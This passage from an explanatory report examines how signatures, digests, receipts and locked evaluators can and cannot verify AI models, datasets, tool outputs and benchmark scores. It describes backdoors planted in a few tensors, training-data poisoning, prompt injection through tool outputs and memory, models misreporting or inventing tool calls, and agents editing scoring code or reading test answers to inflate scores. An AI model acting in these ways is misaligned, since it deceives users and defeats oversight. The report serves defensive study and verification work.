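Datasets can have digests and signatures in the same way, and an OpenSSF manifest can list a dataset beside the weights. Gan and Ghodsi's *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's format to machine-learning artifacts and focuses on computing the digests, because the files are large. Cesarano and Monperrus describe version-control systems for data, such as DVC and lakeFS, that save a dataset as a fixed snapshot, so operators can identify the exact version a training run used. They warn that outside sources can change their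 content or cleaning methods without notice. An operator can detect a change in the data by comparing the digests of two downloads, but can learn the reason only from their own notes.

### A test on a large model

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a manifest check on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The researchers had given the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, by changing only six tensors, or arrays of parameters, which hold 0.019% of the total. Ordinary use would give little sign of the change. One altered version answered 84 of 100 everyday factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

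The verifier authenticates a signed manifest, recomputes every digest, and rejects missing, additional or modified files. It accepted the clean, signed model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. A shard's digest can show only that something in the shard has changed, so identifying the changed tensors requires a finer comparison. The test covered one model and one kind of alteration, but as with the hash chains, more trials would have added little.

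The test is more useful for showing what a manifest has to cover. The six tensors belong to a component that looks up stored values in a huge table and mixes them into the model's main computation. The alteration changed neither the table nor the main network, so a verifier that checked only those would have passed the altered model.

Fogel and colleagues also say their check can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing system or the build pipeline, or a change made after the check. Later changes are a practical concern for this type of model because a server may keep the big table in its ordinary memory while the model runs. Changing the table there would alter the running model but leave the files on disk intact.

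### Poison that arrives before the signature

Google says users can trust a signed model if its training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, which is the main assumption behind model signing. That condition is not enough, because a model can be trained on bad data even when the infrastructure is sound.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code that DeepSeek R1 then learned from, which let users get around the model's safety training. If the developer had hashed the dataset and signed the model, every check would have passed, because the malicious text was already in the data when it was hashed and nobody changed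 anything afterwards.

Finding such content requires inspecting the data, which gets harder as datasets grow. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the five-billion-sample dataset LAION-5B. Nobody could list all the image generators that developers had derived from it. Signed statements of which dataset went into which model would have made at least a partial list possible, though they wouldn't have revealed the material.

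### Stolen keys and hijacked builds

If a thief copies a publisher's private key, the thief's signatures are indistinguishable from the publisher's. Short-lived keys reduce this risk, but attackers can still get their own code into the build and let the publisher's system sign the result. The best-known older case is SolarWinds, whose compromised software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The Coalition cites it as an example of leaked signing keys, but Enyedi says the attackers put malicious code into the updates, which then went out through signed channels.

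Build provenance has the same weakness, as an attack in 2026 showed. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), they first ran their own code in TanStack's automated build service. That code reached the release build through a shared cache, took the identity token that Sigstore accepts, and used it to publish the files. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

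The malicious TanStack files carried valid provenance, which named the correct repository, build script and build service. Those details were accurate because TanStack's build service had run the release script, but the run included the attackers' code. Sigstore's short-lived keys did not stop the attack, because the attackers took the token while it was in use.

TanStack's builds reached only SLSA's Build Level 2, according to the SLSA project, although several reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that authenticates its provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache and no build can reach the signing secrets. The project argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack. It has an interest in defending its framework, but the argument is specific enough to check. The attackers needed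 a shared cache and a token within reach, and Level 3 forbids both. The project concedes that attackers who fully control the code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that passes verification.

Checking that the malicious files came from the expected build service wouldn't have exposed them, because that service did build them. But both build runs that published them ended with the status "failed", and SLSA estimates that an alert on publications from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. Independent rebuilders, who compile the same source code on their own machines, would not have shared the poisoned cache, so if the build was reproducible, their files would have differed from the published ones.

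Like the TanStack packages, some packages in another outbreak, ChainDrop, had valid SLSA provenance, according to Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools.

Rebuilding doesn't help when the malicious code is in the official source. The XZ Utils backdoor, discovered in 2024, came from a contributor who had gradually won the trust of the compression library's maintainers. Enyedi reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on the library. SLSA has since added a Source Track, which records how each change entered the source code and whether it met the project's review requirements. This record can show that a review took place, but a careful impostor may still get past the reviewers.

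### When a signature scheme weakens

Unlike a thief, someone who could work out a private key from its public key wouldn't need access to the private key. Sigstore users discard their private keys, but that wouldn't help, because the public keys stay in the log for anyone to read.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cryptographic weaknesses without naming the affected algorithms. Their statement therefore doesn't show that anyone can forge a model signature, but it leaves every scheme outside the exempted post-quantum standards in doubt, which matters for signatures that have to last. For example, McCann's proposed system uses Ed25519, a popular scheme that isn't among those standards, though the statement gives no specific evidence against it.

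This matters more the longer a signature has to remain convincing. A user who checks a download this week only needs the scheme to be secure now. But if the scheme has failed by 2036, an auditor who examines the same weights then won't be able to tell from the signature alone whether it was made in 2026 or forged later. A dated entry in a public log would help by showing that the signature existed before anyone could forge it, provided that the log's own digests and signatures are still secure. The renewal method that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described for timestamps serves the same purpose, but only if the owner applies it in time, which may be before anyone outside the two companies learns which algorithms are affected.

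### Old versions and unsigned wrappers

Signed models are as open to replay as signed scores. Last year's weights still pass the signature check after the publisher has found a fault and replaced them. McCann points to The Update Framework (TUF), a software update system that ensures updates are current as well as authentic. In TUF, the publisher regularly signs a small file that leads to the newest version and soon expires, so a user who can't get a fresh copy knows something is wrong. TUF can also survive the theft of a key, because important changes need signatures from several keys and the publisher can replace a lost one. Fogel and colleagues' manifest names an approved version of the model, but a verifier still needs another source to confirm that the approval is current.

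Another mismatch arises when people run a modified copy. Many users prefer quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to take up less memory. Rounding changes the files and therefore their digests, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem. The Coalition says whoever makes a derived model should sign it too. The user then has to trust that signer as well as the original publisher.

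Signed weights can also run inside unsigned software. A program called a wrapper builds the prompt, passes it to the model and formats the answer, usually reading its options from a settings file. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) added harmless text, such as a banner, to the answers by altering only the wrapper and settings file. This succeeded 91% to 100% of the time across five recent models. When signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings file, it succeeded 75% to 82% of the time.

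A signature on the weights can't stop an unsigned wrapper from running, so the drop isn't evidence of partial protection. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, while the altered wrapper itself worked every time. They argue that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the change by construction. This is right if the user accepts only the original publisher's signature. But if the publisher altered the wrapper, the signature will cover the alteration too.

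### Why nobody can check training by repeating it

Compiling the same source code in the same way can be made to produce the same bytes every time, so anyone who rebuilds a program can treat a mismatch with the published version as a sign of possible tampering. Training a large model doesn't have this property, partly because of the arithmetic involved.

Suppose a computer keeps only four digits of every result and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice, and the total is 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1000.8 up to 1001. Real processors keep more digits but round in the same way. Training involves vast numbers of such sums, shared among many processors that may finish in a different order on each run. Every training step builds on the previous one, so small differences can grow.

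Two runs with the same data and settings will therefore usually produce different weights with different digests. An auditor who repeats the firm's fine-tuning should expect a different digest whether or not the firm told the truth. A match would be strong evidence that it did, but an honest firm can't count on one.

Small models can be an exception. For some of their experiments, Fogel and colleagues used a model with 14.2 million parameters and ran everything on a single processor thread, which kept the order of the sums fixed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is more than 12,000 times larger, and training it that way would take far too long. An auditor who accepted a second model that only behaves like the first could miss a backdoor, because the backdoored Qwen model came within three questions of the original on ordinary facts.

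Not every step has this problem. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model to another file format typically gives the same output each time, whereas training and fine-tuning do not. An auditor can therefore split a pipeline into steps to repeat and steps to check by other means. For the small pipeline, the split might look like this:

| Step | Can the auditor repeat it exactly? | What the auditor can do |
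|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the dataset | Yes, if an unchanged copy survives | Compare its digest with the recorded one |
| Fine-tuning the model | No | Check which dataset, base model and settings the signed statement names |
| Converting the weights to another format | Usually | Convert them again and compare digests |
| Marking the 200 answers against the key | Yes | Mark them again and compare scores |

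This limits the doubt about the model's origin to the fine-tuning. The auditor can identify the dataset and base model that supposedly went in and the weights that came out, but has only the signer's claim that those inputs produced those weights. Some developers hope to replace that claim with a record signed by the hardware that ran the training.

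## Can a signed receipt show that a tool output is real?

Anyone who has a model file can hash it again, but a tool output may be impossible to reproduce. In the small pipeline, the agent searched for the best published score on the 200-question test. If an auditor repeats the search a month later, the results may have changed, so a different answer wouldn't show that anyone had lied. The auditor needs a record made at the time of the call, such as a receipt.

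Most published designs are meant to catch a model that misreports its own tool calls, and in tests they do this fairly well. They give much less protection against a dishonest key holder or a tool that returns false data.

### What a receipt contains

In Basu's design, NABAOS, the controller writes a receipt for each tool call and gives the model the output and the receipt's ID. Suppose the search returned three pages, and the highest score on them was 151. The receipt would contain these fields:

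| Field | In the small pipeline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Receipt 27 | Lets the model's reply cite this call |
| Tool name | Web search | Identifies the tool |
| Input digest | Digest of the search request | Ties the receipt to one request |
| Output digest | Digest of everything the tool returned | Reveals later changes to the stored output |
| Result count | 3 | Exposes a wrong count in the reply |
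| Facts | Best score: 151 | Exposes a misquoted name, price, date or score |
| Time and duration | 14:02, 150 milliseconds | Places the call in the run |
| Keyed hash | A tag made with the controller's secret key | Reveals forged or altered receipts |

The controller extracts the facts with fixed rules written for each tool, so the model has no influence over them.

Basu writes that the keyed hash protects the result count, but the printed formula covers only the ID, tool name, two digests and time. If the code follows the formula, someone could change the count or a fact in the receipt and the keyed hash would still be valid. An auditor could notice the change only with the full output, by checking it against the protected output digest and counting the results again.

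### Comparing the reply with the receipts

NABAOS has the model label each claim in its reply with a receipt ID and a type, such as an inference or a direct quotation from a tool. (Basu takes the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source.) The controller looks up each ID, checks the keyed hash, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

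Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. A third of the replies were accurate. The rest each contained one of six kinds of false statement, with 200 scenarios per kind:

| False statement | Example from the small pipeline | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The model cites a second search that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | It says there are no published scores | 91.3% |
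| Wrong fact | It gives the best score as 141 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | It says the search found five pages | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | It says a page doubts the score, when that is the model's own guess | 82.3% |
| Invented source | It cites a page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper's headline detection rate is 91%, but the average across these six equally large groups is 87%. NABAOS flagged 4% of accurate replies. The best alternative in the test, a classifier that looked for suspicious features in the reply, detected 68% of false statements and flagged 10% of accurate replies.

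An invented call cites a receipt that doesn't exist, so a lookup should catch every one. Since 5.8% got through, the weak point is probably reading claims out of the model's prose, not the cryptography. Basu reports a similar problem in Chinese, where the software sometimes misread large numbers because Chinese groups digits by ten thousands. The labels are another weakness, because models supplied them in roughly 85% to 92% of replies, and a model that labels its guesses as tool output can get some of them past the check. Basu also acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the ones inserted for the test.

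Basu argues that receipts suit interactive agents better than zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular reply. Checking receipts added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu took the figures for zero-knowledge proofs from other papers, which report that one system takes minutes per query and another is thousands of times slower than running the model. The two techniques also address different problems. A proof would catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not a correctly run model that misquotes its search results. Receipts can catch the misquotation if the controller is honest.

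### Who holds the key

A keyed hash is enough for an operator to catch its own model inventing a tool result. But it doesn't prove to a customer that the search took place, because the operator holds the secret key and can also make a valid tag for an invented result.

*Epistemic Guard* describes a proxy, a separate program between the controller and the tools, that signs receipts with a private key so that customers can check them but can't forge them. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), MCP itself doesn't guarantee who sent a message or that it arrived unchanged, and many developers therefore add their own signatures or keyed hashes.

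The proxy's receipts record whether a call succeeded, the tool reported a failure, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed during the call. Without this information, a model could claim to have saved a file and cite a genuine call that had failed. In a test with ten calls for each outcome, the proxy classified all 40 correctly. The verifier also rejected all 200 receipts that the author had altered.

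A second program then compares the model's reply with the receipts. In a live test with 60 replies, it flagged 25 of the 26 that made unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 honest ones. Six of these false alarms involved tool names that the program didn't recognize, and the other seven were honest reports of a failed attempt. The receipts did reduce false alarms: without them, the same program flagged 24 of the 34 honest replies.

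The proxy can issue receipts only for calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run commands directly on the machine can act without leaving a receipt. The agent also must not be able to read the private key, so if the key is in a file on the same machine, the proxy should run under a separate user account. These measures don't constrain the operator, who controls the proxy and can have it sign anything. The signature lets a customer hold the operator to what it said about the search, but doesn't prove that what it said is true.

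A tool server could sign its own outputs. In the small pipeline, the search company would sign the three pages, and a customer with the company's public key could check that they came from the company. The operator could no longer invent a result, and if a controller changed the output before the model saw it, the signature wouldn't match. The signature would also have to cover the request and the time, or the operator could present an old answer as a reply to a new question. The operator could still search several times and show only the most convenient result, because one valid receipt doesn't show how many others exist.

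*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension of MCP that lets the controller identify the server behind each message. Companies that make agent software would issue certificates to tool servers, and each message would carry a keyed hash tied to the server's identity. Each message would also include the time and a random number, so that the controller could reject messages that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old. The hashes are weaker evidence for an outsider, because the controller needs the secret key to check them and could therefore have made them itself.

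Model providers can sign what their models produce. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a signature on the model's reasoning, which the company checks when a developer sends the reasoning back in a later request. Google's Gemini interface attaches a similar value, called a thought signature, to tool requests. Developers are supposed to return these values unchanged without interpreting them, so to an outsider they are more like keyed hashes than public signatures. A signature that anyone could check would show that the model produced a particular search request. It still wouldn't authenticate the result if the tool ran outside the provider's systems, because the provider would see only what the controller sent back.

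| Who makes the receipt | Who could forge one | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, with a keyed hash | The operator and anyone else with the key | Holders of the secret key |
| Separate proxy, with a private key | The operator and anyone who steals the key | Anyone with the public key |
| Tool server, with a private key | The tool's company and anyone who steals the key | Anyone with the public key |
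| Model provider, for the model's request | The provider and anyone who steals the key | Only the provider, unless it publishes a way to check |

### Valid receipts for false results and unwanted calls

If the search company's database listed the best score as 151 when it is really 171, every kind of receipt in the table would still be valid, because the error was already in the source.

In Basu's results, 1.3% of the claims that NABAOS marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool's own output contained an error. That figure depends on how often the simulated tools were wrong, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of real tools. Basu also warns that someone who controls a tool could get false information marked "Fully Verified", which might make users trust it more than they would without any check.

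A receipt can also be valid for a call that the user never wanted. Tool outputs sometimes contain text written to look like instructions, which a model may follow. This is called prompt injection. If text in one of the three pages leads the agent to email the firm's customer list to a stranger, the controller will send the request as usual. Maloyan (2026) says in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that AttestMCP would give such a call a valid tag. The tag confirms where the call came from and that nobody changed it in transit, but not that the user intended it. The record may still help an investigator, since it accurately shows that the agent sent the email.

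In Maloyan's design, the protection comes from a permission table that lists the tools and inputs allowed in a session. The software locks the table before any outside text reaches the model, so injected instructions can't add to it. If the table doesn't allow email, the software refuses the call even though its tag is valid. If the table allows email to any address, the call passes both checks.

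Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios with five tool servers and three models from 2024. The share of successful attacks fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. AttestMCP also labels requests that come from a server and asks the user before data moves between servers, so this result doesn't show how much the keyed hash helps on its own. In a separate comparison, asking the user cut the success rate of attacks that spread between servers from 61.3% to 31.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 94.2% to 87.4%.

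The researchers assumed that users would read each question carefully, and they concede that many people may click "Allow" out of habit. They didn't test attackers who had adapted to the defence. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came through content the tools had legitimately retrieved.

### Signed tools with hidden code

A tool's publisher can also sign the tool itself. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested validly signed tools that do their advertised job but contain hidden code that leaks data. One tool, which extracts text from scanned documents, kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and included it in a later request to an approved text-recognition service. A receipt for the later call would look normal because the tool returned the right text.

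The researchers ran this tool under Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and internet addresses that a tool can reach. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address when its network controls were on. But it let the salary sheet through in all three trials under each of its seven configurations, because the text-recognition service was on the approved list. Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug, since the system was designed to control where data goes, not which data goes there.

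Their own defence, GERMLINE, assumes that hidden code may run and limits what it can see:

1. GERMLINE starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, it works out which data each destination may receive, using labels that the operator has assigned.
3. It makes disposable copies of the clean process and gives each copy only the data that its destinations may see.
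4. A separate program, called a broker, sends each outgoing request only from the copy made for that destination.
5. GERMLINE discards the copies when the call ends.

The copy that contacts the text-recognition service has therefore never held the salary sheet.

To measure leaks, the researchers put a unique marker in each confidential item and searched everything the tools sent out. They ran 51 attack cases three times under each kind of protection:

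| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check with a fixed publisher key | 114 |
| The same, with confidentiality labels on tool outputs | 108 |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 |
| GERMLINE with a single copy that holds all the data | 9 |
| GERMLINE | 0 |

Aun and colleagues wrote these attacks themselves, so zero leaks here doesn't give a leak rate for malicious tools in general. They also tested 91 variants generated by a language model, and GERMLINE leaked nothing in any of them. A list of approved addresses would have stopped 71 of the variants. Their stronger argument is a mathematical proof that no destination can receive data it isn't cleared for, whatever the tool's code does. The proof assumes that the operator labelled the data correctly and that the copies are properly isolated,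 and it doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of requests.

GERMLINE prevents leaks much more reliably than it reveals the malicious tools behind them. It detected suspicious differences between copies in only 12 of the 153 runs, three for each of four tools. For three of those tools, it produced evidence that an outsider could check by running the same signed release again. In the comparison with Meta's system, it stopped the salary-sheet leak but produced no evidence, because the copy had nothing extra to send. The operator could go on using the tool without learning that its publisher was dishonest.

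The researchers tested GERMLINE's compatibility by making 780 calls to four unmodified MCP servers, which tell the time, fetch web pages, query databases and manage code. Every output matched the unprotected server's, apart from the current time. The median call took 39 to 110 milliseconds, depending on the tool, compared with 1 to 18 milliseconds without protection. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B completed all seven of its document tasks with GERMLINE in place.

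Some tools fit the design less well. A tool that keeps notes in its own working memory loses them after each call unless its developer moves them to storage that GERMLINE manages. The search tool in the small pipeline runs on another company's server, so GERMLINE can't copy it and relies on strict confidentiality labels for the tool's replies. GERMLINE also protects only against leaks. If hidden code changed the best score from 171 to 151, GERMLINE would pass the false score to the agent.

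### Signed memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so a false or malicious note can influence work long after someone planted it. A signed memory store checks each record's signature or keyed hash and drops any record that fails before the model sees it. In tests, the store described in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. The paper describes this as a test of whether the code works, not of resistance to attackers who adapt. A separate simulation covered 37 models and four scenarios in which injected content told the agent to delete files. The models issued the delete command in 45.2% of runs, but in 2.5% when a notice replaced the unsigned content.

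The checks don't establish that an authorised party's request is a good one. In 31 of 42 trials, someone with a valid access token got the agent to delete files that the token covered.

They also protect only what passes through the memory store. A web page that the agent reads during a task goes straight to the model with no signature to check, so it can mislead the model during that task. *Epistemic Guard*'s memory store does not save such text, or the model's own prose, as verified information. In a test, it blocked all 100 unauthorised writes and accepted all 200 authorised ones.

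Records from an approved source can also be wrong. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) describes a system that signs every change to an agent's memory, and stresses that cryptographic integrity doesn't make the remembered content true. If the agent stores the mistaken best score of 151 with a valid signature, the memory will return 151 in every later session.

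## Which changes to evaluation results can be detected?

The firm reports on its website that its new model answered 143 of 200 questions correctly. That score could be misleading for four reasons. Someone could have edited the number after the scoring program produced it, or changed the scoring program. The model could have trained on the test's answers. Or the firm could have changed its plans after seeing the results. For example, it may have planned to publish the average of three runs. The three runs in the toy log scored 143, 131 and 128, and the firm published the highest score instead of the average, 134.

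Each problem calls for a different record:

| Problem | In the small pipeline | Record that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited score | 143 becomes 153 | A signature over the original score |
| Altered scoring code | The program marks blank answers as correct | A digest of the approved scoring program |
| Leaked test data | The fine-tuning program reads the answer key | A log of the files the program opened |
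| Changed study design | The firm publishes its best run, not the average | A digest of the plan, anchored before the first run |

The signed statement has to include the digests of the model, the questions, the answer key and the scoring program as well as the number 143, because the firm could attach a signature over the number alone to any model. Digests are least useful against leaked test data. If the fine-tuning program opens the answer key, every digest in the pipeline still matches, because reading a file doesn't change it.

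Some evaluation tools don't yet protect even the number they report. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common format for testing agents built with different software. Their current version produces unsigned reports, which they say any party in the chain could edit. They plan to add signatures over the reports and digests of the test definition and the agent's version. They also plan to seal the expected answers, so that the software can check an agent's output against them but the agent's developers can't read them. They haven't yet run a controlled test of the protocol.

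A record of the scoring code's version can mislead if someone has edited the code since saving that version. The experiments in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used log headers that give both the version and a flag for unsaved changes. One run started with the flag on, most likely because of a script still under development, and the paper discloses this. Without the flag, a reader would have assumed that the run used exactly the saved version.

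### Locking the scoring program and the test data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can edit the program that scores its work. The agent got a folder containing data, a training program and a scoring program, and proposed code changes to raise a model's score. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents ran on either TinyLlama or a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both small, old chat models.

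Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training program reads the test data or its answers. To detect both, their software checks whether the scoring program's digest has changed and logs the files that the training program opens. It can also compute the score itself, using a clean copy of the scoring program from outside the agent's folder.

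The researchers compared four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes. They first ran scripted attacks that always tried both kinds of cheating, with 40 episodes per task. That makes 120 episodes for each regime and model, and the results were the same for both models:

| Trust regime | Program that sets the score | Test data during training | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
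| Mutable | The agent's copy | Readable | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Evaluator locked | The clean copy | Readable | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Training access denied | The agent's copy | Blocked | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Fully locked | The clean copy | Blocked | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Locking the evaluator stopped tampering but not leakage, and denying access during training did the reverse. As with the hash chains, these all-or-nothing results mainly confirm that the code works, but they also show why an operator needs both defences. Even if nobody has tampered with the scoring program, its count of correct answers means little when the model has already seen the answers.

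The locked regimes protect the score by computing it with a clean copy of the scoring program, which gives the right score whether or not the agent tampered with its own copy. They don't rely on the digest for this, because a changed digest shows that someone has altered the scoring program but not what the score should have been.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents without a script, asking them to improve the score and saying nothing about cheating. They ran 240 episodes for each regime and model. The agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the episodes, and the log recorded no attempts to read test data during training. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the scoring code was unlocked, and none did when it was locked.

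The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in general, because it counts any change to the scoring program, whatever the reason. It also combines two kinds of agent, and a rate of exactly one half could mean that one kind always made such changes and the other never did. The finding of no leakage is also uncertain, because the file log can miss reads by other programs that the training program starts.

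As a control, the researchers ran an agent that changed nothing, and their detectors raised no false alarms in 120 episodes per regime and model. But in 11 of the 240 control episodes under the mutable regime, the reported score differed from the reference score. The researchers labelled these cases inconclusive because noise or small differences between copies of a dataset can also cause a mismatch. An auditor whose score differs from the firm's therefore needs further evidence, such as a changed digest, before alleging tampering.

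Locking the evaluator made the unscripted agents' episodes 25% to 31% longer at the median, but the full lock added only about 2% in the control episodes. The clean copy still runs on the operator's machine, which is why *Attestable Audits* (2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) use attested hardware for evaluations.

### Plans fixed before the run

None of these measures would stop the firm from publishing its best score instead of the average, because all three scores are genuine and the log entries haven't changed. A reader needs to know what the firm planned, so the firm has to anchor a digest of its plan before the first run. When the firm later publishes the plan, the reader can check it against the digest and see that the published score should have been 134.

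Even with an anchored plan, the firm could have run the test privately the week before and written the plan to suit the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that avoided this problem by planning for models that didn't exist yet, so nobody could have tried the analysis on them beforehand. On 25 March 2026, the researchers filed their datasets, settings and exclusion rules with an outside registry. They committed to testing later models from four companies, which then released six that met the study's criteria.

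Withholding results also limits a team's ability to revise its choices to suit them. The protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) keeps an AI research agent's final scores sealed until a rule registered in advance has fixed which result counts. Starting an audit also uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if nobody finishes it, so a team can't keep starting audits and ignore those that go badly.

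#### VeriLoop

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe software that supervises research agents. It keeps a ledger of each claim's wording, measure and dataset, and marks a claim as supported only when it passes seven gates:

| Gate | Requirement | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The logs are complete and unchanged | Each file's size, digest and completion marker |
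| G2 | The agent did as many repeats as planned | The number declared |
| G3 | The agent didn't use test data to select a result | The agent's declaration |
| G4 | The agent ran every comparison method | A ledger entry for each declared method |
| G5 | The agent measured the effect of removing components | The number declared, and a log file |
| G6 | The claim's wording is older than its latest evidence | Sequence numbers in the ledger |
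| G7 | The logs report uncertainty, if the plan has three or more repeats | Margins of error and similar notation in the logs |

Several gates rely on what the agent reports about itself. An agent that chose its best model by looking at test scores could pass G3 by declaring that it hadn't. G6 checks the order of entries within the ledger, but Yang and colleagues say this doesn't show that a claim was made before the run unless someone has anchored the ledger externally. A user can also waive a failed gate by giving a written reason, and the software doesn't verify the user's identity.

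The researchers removed the ledgers from the material used in the paper's main test, so the test doesn't measure how well the gates work. It covers other parts of VeriLoop, which they ran on 16 folders of research output, seven of them defective. One program traces the numbers in a report back to the logs, and another scans the code for patterns such as results typed in by hand. Together they blocked five of the seven defective folders, but also two of the nine sound ones.

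One of the five catches was accidental. A report gave a sales total as 720.591 when the logged monthly figures add up to 720.587. The tracing program blocked the folder because the report had converted other figures into different units, and would have blocked the folder even if the total had been correct.

Yang and colleagues also had language models audit the same files. OpenAI's Codex identified all seven defective folders and approved all nine sound ones, in each of three repeats. Claude Sonnet missed one defect, a calculation that divided by the wrong total, in all six attempts.

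The researchers had already seen these 16 folders when they finished the mechanical checks, so the detection rate may be lower on new material. They then tried the checks on 18 unseen reports, but none had the defects they were looking for. The tracing program wrongly flagged two of the 289 numbers it checked.

VeriLoop found discrepancies in other people's work, including 25 results in seven papers published as examples of a system called AI-Researcher. These results were either missing from the public logs or higher than any value in them. One paper reported scores of up to 0.1226 on a measure whose highest logged value was 0.0693. This kind of check needs no signatures, but it works only if the logs are genuine and the publisher has released all of them.

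#### Study contracts

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) explains why a reviewer needs the plan to detect missing runs. Suppose a reviewer receives a folder containing one scoring run. If the plan called for one run, the folder is complete, but if it called for three, two are missing. The folder is identical in both cases, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't tell which case applies without the plan.

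One proposal is a study contract that a person approves before the agent starts. Digests link the approved plan to the program that turns it into individual runs, the instructions for each run and the results. Changing any part that the approval covers cancels the approval. The contract also lists the expected runs. If it lists 24 and only 20 succeed, the record has to account for the other four, and repeating a failed run doesn't add to the total.

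The agent can propose changes to the contract but can't approve them. In a test of this rule and similar ones, the software refused 11 of 14 unauthorised actions. The test never reached the other three, so Waks and Glocker don't count the result as a pass.

The contract checker was tested on eight pairs of study packages, each with one sound version and one faulty one. It blocked all eight faulty packages and none of the sound ones. Eighteen language models also judged the packages, without seeing the contracts. They flagged a fault in 104 of 144 judgements on faulty packages and never called a faulty package sound. In most of the remaining cases they declined to decide, as their instructions required when evidence was insufficient.

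The models did well at detecting contradictions within a package. For example, 17 of the 18 flagged a claim about real-world performance that rested only on internal tests. They rarely flagged omissions. Only two flagged that there was no rule for dividing the data, and only one flagged that a required results file was missing.

The comparison favored the checker, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge, because it had the approved plan and a rule written for the particular fault, while the models had neither. The results fit the argument about missing information, but they don't show that fixed rules are better than models at judging the same evidence.

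Waks and Glocker also assume that the agent can't rewrite the observations from each run. In the small pipeline, the controller writes those observations, so a customer who distrusts the operator can't rely on them.

#### XScientist

*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) applies a similar idea to research that continues over many sessions. It stores hypotheses, experiments, results and claims as separate objects, each identified by a digest of its contents. A correction creates a new object linked to the old one, and failed experiments stay in the history if the agent recorded them.

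Luo took the records of 20 real runs that trained simple classifiers on a public breast cancer dataset and made six altered copies of each. The six alterations were changed code, a changed score, missing code, a circular link between experiments, a link to a missing item, and a value of the wrong type. XScientist's combined checks rejected all 120 altered copies and accepted all 20 originals.

No single check did this. The digest check accepted the faulty links, because the experiments they connected hadn't changed. Rerunning the code didn't reveal that it had been changed, because Luo had added only a line that printed text, which left the score the same.

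Ordinary version control and a digest of the whole folder also detected all 120 alterations. They had the advantage of an intact reference copy kept elsewhere, whereas XScientist compared each record with the digests inside it. XScientist's reports identify the faulty link or value and not just the file that changed, but Luo didn't test whether this helps reviewers.

The test doesn't cover a dishonest operator. Luo writes that an operator who controls the source code, data, records and trust settings can construct a consistent false history and recompute the digests to match. Timestamps inside the record don't establish that the plan came before the experiment either. An outside examiner's signature on the files wouldn't help if the examiner were colluding with the operator.

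### Genuine results that are out of date

Suppose the firm signs its score of 143, and a month later the test's authors correct ten mistakes in their answer key. The signature is still valid, but marking the same answers against the new key might give 138. Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so firms have a reason to reuse old results.

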